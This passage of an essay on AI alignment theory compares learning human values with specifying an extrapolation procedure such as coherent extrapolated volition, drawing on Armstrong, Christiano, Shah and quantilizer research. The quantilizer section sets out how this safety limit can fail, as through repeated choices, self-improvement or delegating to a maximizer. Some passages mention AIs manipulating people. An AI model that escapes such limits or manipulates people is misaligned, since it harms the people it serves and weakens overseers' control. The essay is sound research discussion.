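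Steiner wants an AI to model people as they want to be modeled. A smoker's behavior may be easiest to predict by assuming that he values cigarettes, but he may want others to treat his smoking as an addiction. In Steiner's sketch, the AI considers a huge number of models that predict the world, each with a different hypothesis about what the smoker values. It scores these models, uses them to learn how he wants others to model him, adjusts the scoring rules slightly accordingly, and repeats the process. The smoker's wishes can improve the rules, but they can't provide the first set, because the AI needs some rules to find out what he wishes. Steiner lists the choice of this first set among the unsolved problems.

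He joked that it is bad publicity to begin every explanation by saying that humans have no actual preferences. Armstrong suggested saying instead that they have no consistent ones, and that the AI will look for a good approximation that covers the contradictions. These formulations differ more than they seem to, because an approximation can be better or worse at matching something, while Steiner thinks there is nothing to match until somebody has chosen a model.

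Economists have had a similar dispute. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized a common way of judging what is good for people who make mistakes. It treats a person as an "inner rational agent" with sensible preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Economists who use this method hope to recover the inner agent's preferences by correcting for the distortions. The three argue that psychology gives no reason to believe such an agent exists.

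In one thought experiment, a cafeteria customer tends to take whichever food he sees first, cake or fruit. Even if he had complete information, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control, the display could still affect how much he felt like eating cake, and no rule of logic forbids him to act on that feeling. Perfect reasoning therefore might not uncover a preference that was the same for every display.

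This is a strong objection to any method that expects to find a person's values by subtracting their errors, which dividing the person into a planner and a reward function encourages. The objection applies where the facts are already known and the person's feelings still vary with the circumstances, as they did with the price of the violin. Correcting errors can still give a definite answer in other cases. For example, Fred wants the diamond, so telling him which box contains it settles what he would choose.

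Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target even where people have them. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct it from reasons and from values such as honesty or beauty, and an AI that doesn't know those reasons can't tell how the preference should extend to new cases. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather model a decision in stages, in which a person evaluates her options in several ways, weighs these evaluations against each other where she can, and then chooses.

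Sometimes a person can't weigh two options against each other. She may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security without political freedom. She may rank neither above the other without regarding them as equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the choice, and it may not. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An AI that maximized a utility function might push people, before they had formed any view of their own, toward careers or forms of society that it ranked higher.

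Armstrong argues that utility functions can capture practically any preferences, even absurdly inconsistent ones, and that anything else will change with the order in which a person faces her choices. This answers the objection that utility functions are too simple, but not the objection that some comparisons are missing from a person's preferences, since a complete ranking fills those gaps with answers she never gave. Reflection may close some of them. London and Mohseni prove that, under mild conditions, there is some chance of finding a version of an option that is better by all the conflicting values, so nobody has to weigh them, though they don't prove that such an option will exist in any particular case.

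An obvious reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, which they accept as a partial solution, is to aim for what people would prefer if they were better informed. This works when preferences change because people learn or think harder. It gives no guidance when someone's preferences have adapted to oppression or addiction, or when she has deliberately become a different kind of person, because neither her earlier nor her later preferences are better informed. An AI that serves only her current preferences may change them in undesirable ways. Averaging over her past, present and future selves requires someone to decide how much each self counts.

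Their alternative is to align each AI system with standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and to have the people affected negotiate these standards. They accept learned reward functions for limited tasks such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade one value against another. This plan is reasonable for the world they recommend, in which many AI systems each do a limited job. But it gives up the ambitious goal, because the standards of a good assistant don't determine what an AI should do with the far future if nobody is there to assist.

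Armstrong responds to doubts about true values by arguing that an adequate synthesis is enough. He agrees that there is no "true essence of human value", and takes this as a reason for hope as well as caution, since a method can't fail by missing a target that doesn't exist. The result only has to be good by the informal standards people have now. He compares a person who gives equal weight to the total and the average happiness of a population with one who splits the weight 45 to 55. A powerful AI would create very different worlds for the two, and an AI built for one of them would rate the other's world as very bad. But most people don't hold such views precisely enough to care about the difference. Armstrong argues that if a 50–50 split would not be a disaster, a 45–55 split should not be one either.

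Armstrong adds that even a rough approximation of the ideal synthesis would avoid the worst outcomes. For example, an AI might consider ending all meaningful relationships because they sometimes cause pain. Anyone can see that most people would reject this, so a very intelligent AI trying to approximate the synthesis would see it too. When a reader asked how anyone could be confident that the ideal synthesis captured what people care about, he replied that much of the agenda is an argument for this, but that more research was needed.

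The argument is convincing for failures that people would recognize, but weaker for the situations that made present preferences insufficient in the first place. People have no settled view on whether a world of willing slaves would be a disaster, so an AI can't avoid that world by predicting their verdict. Small differences in method might also matter more in these situations than in Armstrong's sweet shop example. There, a different rule for applying one meta-preference was enough to reverse the decision, and the same kind of reversal could determine which beings count morally.

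Armstrong accepts a test of this kind. He told the Future of Life Institute that if a slight change to the synthesis led to a disaster, something would have gone wrong with the whole approach. He wants experiments to look for such failures, but explains that more data alone would not reveal them. Designers can check whether a program has learned to win a game, but they have no ideal outcome to compare with a synthesis of somebody's values, so they can't tell from the data whether they have simplified those values too much.

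## Judging whether learning is easier than specifying the extrapolation

Armstrong's synthesis leaves its designers with many choices, from how to word a question to what effect a meta-preference has. Ambitious value learning was meant to spare people from writing a procedure for extrapolating values. If designers must first specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and which of her preferences outrank others, they may still have to write most of that procedure.

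### The argument that learning saves nothing

The argument combines claims that several researchers have defended separately:

1. An AI that serves a person better than she could serve herself needs an account of her mistakes. Christiano argues for this, since a perfect model of her would only allow the AI to copy her. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah explains why a copy would not be enough: economic incentives would probably lead people to use unsafe methods that outperform humans.
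2. Her behavior does not supply this account. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner.
3. Somebody therefore has to supply it, at least in part, as an assumption. Shah adds that other schemes for learning a good utility function typically turn out to contain an assumption about mistakes too.
4. A full account covers mistakes of belief, reasoning and self-knowledge, so it says what she would want without them. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, supports part of this claim. He points out that judging one final value against another seems to require a further standard in the background.
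5. An extrapolation procedure also says what she would want without these mistakes. This is how the LessWrong entry describes CEV for a single person.

It follows that anyone who could give the learner a full account of mistakes could already write the extrapolation procedure. The three directions in which CEV extrapolates people do correspond closely to parts of a mistake model:

| How CEV changes the person | Part of the mistake model | Example |
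|---|---|---|
| More knowledge | False or missing beliefs | Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B |
| More arguments considered | Faulty or unfinished reasoning | A man wants revenge and has never thought about what revenge does to civilizations |
| More self-knowledge and self-control | Wrong beliefs about one's motives, habits, temptations | A campaigner mistakes his bitterness for goodness of heart |

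The "coherent" part of CEV has no counterpart in the table. An account of one woman's mistakes doesn't determine how to combine her wishes with other people's, or whether to count the wishes of children, animals and the dead. Inferring a single utility function for humanity requires answering the same questions, so they give neither approach an advantage.

### Two meanings of "mistake"

The weak point of the argument is that "mistake" has two meanings. A person can fail to get what she values now, as the woman in the sweet shop does when she buys out of habit. She can also value something she would stop valuing if she reflected on it, as the campaigner against green shoes does.

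An AI can greatly outperform people just by helping them get what they value now. A navigation program with data on road closures gets a driver to her destination sooner than she could alone, without predicting whether she would still want to go there after years of thought. Outperforming her therefore requires only an account of how her choices fall short of her present values, while extrapolation also requires an account of how those values differ from the ones she would endorse after such reflection.

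The argument thus fails for a learner with modest aims. It is much stronger for a learner intended to replace CEV, because such a learner must return reflectively endorsed values. Its designers, like CEV's, have to decide, for example, whether a man makes a mistake when he acts on a value he would abandon after hearing an argument he hasn't yet heard.

### The same decisions can take different amounts of work

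The LessWrong entry gives an example of a decision that neither approach can avoid. Someone prefers onions to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. There are several reasonable ways to help her:

- Give her whatever she would pick if she had to choose among all three at once.
- Measure how intensely she enjoys each topping and give her the one she enjoys most.
- Let her choose for herself and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous.
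- Work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences are circular.

A learner that gives each topping a number cannot fit all three of her choices. It must treat at least one as a mistake, and it needs a rule for deciding which. The rule could be based on what she would pick if offered all three toppings, or on what she would say after learning that her choices form a circle. The designer of a learner therefore faces the same decision as the designer of an extrapolation procedure.

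Learning the extrapolation and specifying it may still take very different amounts of work, because people can recognize many things that they can't define. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay on how to give an AI human values, mentions the ability to identify dog breeds in pictures. People can do this, but they can't describe their method precisely enough to program it. Machine learning made that description unnecessary, since a computer can learn from labeled pictures. If people can also recognize temptations and bad arguments, they could teach a learner with examples instead of definitions.

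According to the essay, learning is less promising for values, because people don't even agree that they know how to act ethically. This objection is strong for the world of willing slaves, where people would give conflicting labels or none, but much weaker for Fred and the diamond, where almost anyone would say that he asked for the wrong box.

Writing down a procedure, like learning, can avoid the need to specify everything by hand. In the LessWrong entry's example, two scientists disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would accept an AI that had the other's figure built in, but both might accept one that weighs experimental evidence by agreed rules. A rule for finding answers can be far shorter than the answers, and easier to agree on.

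### A few assumptions and a great deal of data

Supporters of value learning can reply that designers need to supply only a few assumptions and that data will determine the rest. The sweet shop example shows how this could work. A value of +2.2 with no habit fits the woman's purchases as well as a value of −0.7 with a habit that determines 85% of her visits.

Suppose the designer assumes that the customer never acts out of habit when she orders a day ahead. The learner then lets her order ahead on 99 days, and she orders sweets on 33 of them. Her odds of ordering sweets are 1 to 2, so under noisy rationality sweets are worth ln 0.5, or about −0.7, to her. Her visits to the shop fit this value only if habit decides 85% of them. The designer supplied neither the value nor the habit rate. With the same assumption, the learner could find both for every other customer, and perhaps for people who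 smoke or check their phones too often.

Supplying an assumption can thus take much less work than supplying a complete account of mistakes, but the data can't show whether the assumption is true. The woman may be unrealistically virtuous when she orders ahead, just as the pregnant woman may have refused anesthetics because she couldn't imagine the pain. In that case the learner would make the same error about every customer, and more orders would only make its wrong estimates more precise. The amount of work saved also depends on how many such assumptions are needed to cover a whole life, which nobody knows.

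Reasoning mistakes are especially hard to handle this way. A reader of Shah's essay asked whether an AI could watch people trying to solve philosophical problems and learn to solve them better than people do. Such an AI could supply the "more arguments" that CEV calls for. But to improve on the philosophers, it would have to tell their good arguments from their bad ones, and a record of what they wrote doesn't show which are which.

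The reader considered a less demanding goal, in which the AI learns only not to manipulate people or interfere while they think. This might be enough if there were only one AI. But if other people's AIs might try to manipulate someone, her own AI would have to protect her without blocking every attempt to change her mind, so it would have to tell manipulation from honest argument. The reader thought an AI able to do this would be only a small step from one that could actively help her reason, so the less demanding goal might not be much easier.

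### Settling for an approximate answer

The learner may not need the exact utility function. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* recommends aiming for an adequate result rather than an elegant one. An adequate result doesn't lead to disaster by the person's current standards, and it gives each of her strong values a strong influence unless her other values strongly conflict with it. Shah also thinks methods that clearly won't find the true utility function are worth pursuing, because they might find one that is good enough.

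A powerful AI searches for the outcome its utility function scores highest, and an outcome can score very high because the function is wrong about it. The AI therefore doesn't encounter the function's errors at random, and a function that is nearly right about ordinary life can still lead to a terrible result.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to make such errors less dangerous. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a "quantilizer" starts from a distribution of actions that its designers trust, called γ, such as the actions a human might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q. Since it never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, any cost c that is never negative satisfies

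E[c under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) E[c under γ].

For example, suppose a person is equally likely to adopt any of 1,000 plans, and the learned utility function mistakenly ranks a disastrous one first. The person has a 0.1% chance of choosing the disaster, while a maximizer always chooses it. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% has a 1% chance, and one that chooses from the top 1% has a 10% chance. Taylor proved that quantilization is the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, notes that this matters when designers can describe a safe way to behave but know almost nothing about what could go wrong, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback already penalizes a model for moving too far from its starting point.

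Quantilizers help less with mistakes that people make often. *When to use quantilization* assumes that a teacher may forget to mention some failures in the reward function, but not the ones she frequently commits herself. This assumption fails for the woman in the sweet shop if the learner wrongly values sweets at +2.2. Purchases, which make up 90% of her behavior, then rank above refusals, so a quantilizer that chooses from the top 10% always buys. If sweets are really worth −0.7 to her, she loses 0.7 per visit, compared with 0.63 when she shops for herself. The quantilizer does her hardly any more harm than she does herself, so its guarantee holds, but it doesn't correct her mistake.

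Other limits matter more for an AI that is supposed to surpass people:

- Suppose only one human plan in a billion is as good as the plan the AI should find. To choose such a plan reliably, it must set q at about a billionth, and the guarantee then allows a billion times the expected cost of human behavior.
- Repeated choices weaken the guarantee. An AI that chooses from the top 10% ten times in a row can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was under γ. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.
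- Quantilization gives the best guarantee when the utility function overestimates how well the AI is doing, according to Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* If the function underestimates performance, either imitating people or maximizing the function has a better guarantee.
- A quantilizer is unlikely to hand its decisions to a maximizer if γ makes doing so very improbable. But as *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out, it has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.

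*Embedded Agency* also raises the questions of where the trusted distribution comes from and how to choose the level of risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance while increasing the danger, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Quantilizers can therefore make an approximate utility function safer to use, but mostly by keeping the AI close to what people already do.

Another common suggestion is to keep the AI uncertain about which utility function is right. An uncertain AI has reason to ask questions and avoid rash actions, but Shah explains why this doesn't solve the problem of mistakes. Once the AI has learned everything it can, it will maximize the average of the remaining utility functions, which is itself a single utility function.

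In the sweet shop, watching the woman never changes the relative probabilities of the two values, +2.2 and −0.7. If the designer starts the AI at 50% for each, the average value of sweets is

0.5 × 2.2 + 0.5 × (−0.7) = 0.75,

and the AI always buys them. If the designer starts it at 80% for the habit, the average is −0.12 and the AI never buys them. The designer's starting probabilities decide what the AI does, just as a mistake model would. Shah adds that most researchers don't regard uncertainty as a solution to this problem, although it has other uses.

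### Extrapolation on top of a learner

The layered design in the LessWrong entry combines learning and extrapolation, which the argument so far has treated as rivals. People would write a short instruction to carry out CEV and teach the AI what it means.

This undermines the argument's assumption that somebody has to write out the full account of mistakes. The learner at the bottom needs a mistake model, since instructors misspeak and leave things out. But it only has to infer what a few living people mean by their words, and they can answer its questions and correct it. Their corrections are more reliable than any evidence available to a learner about the values people would hold after long reflection. The top layer would also supply the background standard that Petersen thought a learner of final values would lack.

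A learner without the top layer could be perfectly accurate and still produce a terrible future. In the LessWrong entry's example, the ancient Greeks might have told a superintelligence to arrange as many glorious deaths in battle as possible. A machine that had learned their values by watching them might have pursued the same goal. Predicting what people will value in a thousand years doesn't solve the problem, because the AI affects those future values and people might damage their own minds in the meantime. The Greeks would have needed a standard for which changes in values are improvements, such as changes that follow from learning new facts.

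Adding the extrapolation layer makes the system harder to check. If the Greeks had looked at the result of their CEV before running it, the lack of glorious deaths would have horrified them, and they might have rejected it. If they had refused to look, a flaw in their work could have destroyed the world. The entry suggests letting one person look at the result and answer only yes or no, so the others can't adjust it to their taste. The developers of an ambitious value learner would face the same choice. If they retrained it whenever its conclusions shocked them, they would teach it the values they already had.

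The layers also depend on one another. If the learner misunderstands what "know more" means, the AI may competently carry out the wrong extrapolation. According to the entry, the arrangement is also expected to last only until the CEV agent first rewrites itself. Still, in Yudkowsky's picture, learning teaches the AI what people mean by extrapolation, which is a more plausible task than replacing it.

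### Letting people find their own mistakes

If a value learner needs a complete account of mistakes in advance, learning could even be harder than extrapolation. A person who thinks for long enough can discover many of her own mistakes, so an extrapolation procedure doesn't have to list them. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) uses this idea. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for telling an AI how to find the right goal without stating the goal.

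The proposal defines a utility function in three steps:

1. Make a precise mathematical model of one person's brain.
2. Describe a simulated environment in which the modeled person can spend a very long time thinking about what is good, with powerful resources to help.
3. Take as the AI's utility function whatever the person finally decides on.

The definition is exact even if nobody runs the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but extremely hard to compute. The AI would have to estimate the simulation's result. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution to controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precise goal an AI could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences.

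Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* gives a later version in the form of questions and answers. The person receives a question Q and has a few days to answer it. She can run experiments, write programs and talk to friends. She can also consult a function J that instantly answers any other question. Write R_J(Q) for the answer she gives after consulting J. Then J represents her considered judgment if

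J(Q) = R_J(Q)

for every question, so that more thought with J's help would not change any answer. A theorem about fixed points guarantees that at least one such function exists, provided that its answers can be random.

Chess shows why the function could be powerful. To find out whether White can win from a position, she asks J about each position White could reach in one move. If White can win from any of these, White can win from the original position. She would answer each of those questions the same way, so correct judgments about finished games would lead, move by move, to correct judgments about the opening.

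Christiano was optimistic about this definition but saw two ways it could fail. First, a person might not know how to use the function. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy, for example, would be no better than her first reaction. Christiano thinks adults may have passed a threshold that small children have not, since adults know to ask how they should approach a question. Second, the definition could have a fixed point that is stable but worthless. For example, J might return an answer that persuades anyone who reads it to give the same answer to every question.

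Both versions remove the need to list mistakes. If long thought would make the man bent on revenge change his mind, the definition takes this into account even if nobody has a theory of revenge. But someone still has to choose the conditions for thinking. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* illustrates this with hunger. Hungry people think less clearly and are less charitable, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the simulation. But people who have never been hungry may have less sympathy for those who are. The designer also has to choose whose brain to model, what surroundings to give it and when to stop. According to the essay, the question of right and wrong has become the question of how long to run the simulation, about which people have much weaker intuitions.

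These choices amount to a very short mistake model, which treats whatever the person concludes under the chosen conditions as correct and anything else as possibly mistaken. Christiano's formalization is therefore the clearest evidence that two methods can depend on similar decisions but require very different amounts of writing. Nobody knows how sensitive the result would be to the conditions. The essay predicts that it would be very sensitive, but allows that a person's moral views might settle down if the simulation ran long enough.

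A learner can use the same idea. In the two-stage proposal, it learns how a person wants to reflect, then takes her values from the lives in which she reflects that way. It no longer needs a complete list of mistakes, because it relies on her reflection to find them. But it is then using an extrapolation procedure, so it can't count as a replacement for one.

Predicting centuries of imaginary thought might also be too hard for an AI, and people in such strange conditions might reach bad conclusions. Christiano has since explored a version in which people live in the real world, protected by their AI, and say what they want for their own future. The AI's prediction task is easier in this version, but keeping people safe during the process becomes part of the problem.

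### What narrow learning gives up

Narrow value learning avoids most of these difficulties, since an AI that helps a woman with limited tasks needs only a simple model of her mistakes, or none. But such an AI doesn't learn what she would want after long reflection, so it cannot plan the far future on her behalf.

Christiano has suggested that narrow value learning could still contribute to ambitious value learning. An AI might not have learned what a woman would ultimately value, but it could learn that she wants to avoid arithmetic errors, remember what she read yesterday and hear from people who disagree with her. It could help her with these while she does the extrapolation herself by thinking about her values, and her conclusions could then define the target for ambitious value learning.

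A reader of Christiano's essay proposed that whenever a person's preference is unclear, the AI should aim to increase her power to act for herself, even if this predictably gives her less of what she wants. This is a sensible default for an assistant, but the AI still has to make some judgments about what counts as a mistake. For example, keeping sweets in the house gives the woman more options, but so does keeping them out if this frees her from the habit.

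Two position papers from 2026 reject full extrapolation as a target for other reasons. In *Position*, Nikita Kazeev and Bui Nhat Huyen Phan object that CEV still judges everything by what humanity would want. Their minimum standard makes competence the aim and treats accuracy, honesty and lawfulness as limits on how an AI may pursue it. They note that CEV already includes accuracy and competence, since people who "knew more" and "thought faster" would have more of both. Unlike an extrapolated volition, though, these are things researchers can test today, for example by scoring an AI's forecasts. The limits also override anything people might want on reflection. Honesty, for example, would rule out a kind lie that a CEV agent would tell because idealized humanity approved of it.

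This is a more practical standard, but it doesn't answer the question CEV was supposed to settle. Competence means being good at achieving some goal, and Kazeev and Phan leave the goal to the user or to debate between legitimate values. They also recommend research on systems that learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about the consequences. That is extrapolation in one of CEV's three directions, so their plan reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

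In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They describe CEV as a precursor but don't assume that flourishing has a single coherent endpoint. Their target is a changing collection of goals that different people and communities choose for themselves. To avoid paternalism, they would let a user authorize an AI to align her immediate actions with her higher goals.

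A smoker could then tell his AI to treat his wish for a cigarette as a mistake, and neither the AI nor its designers would need a theory of addiction to know which desire to follow. This works well for mistakes that people already recognize in themselves. But the campaigner against green shoes doesn't know about his bitterness, so he would authorize the AI to help with his campaign.
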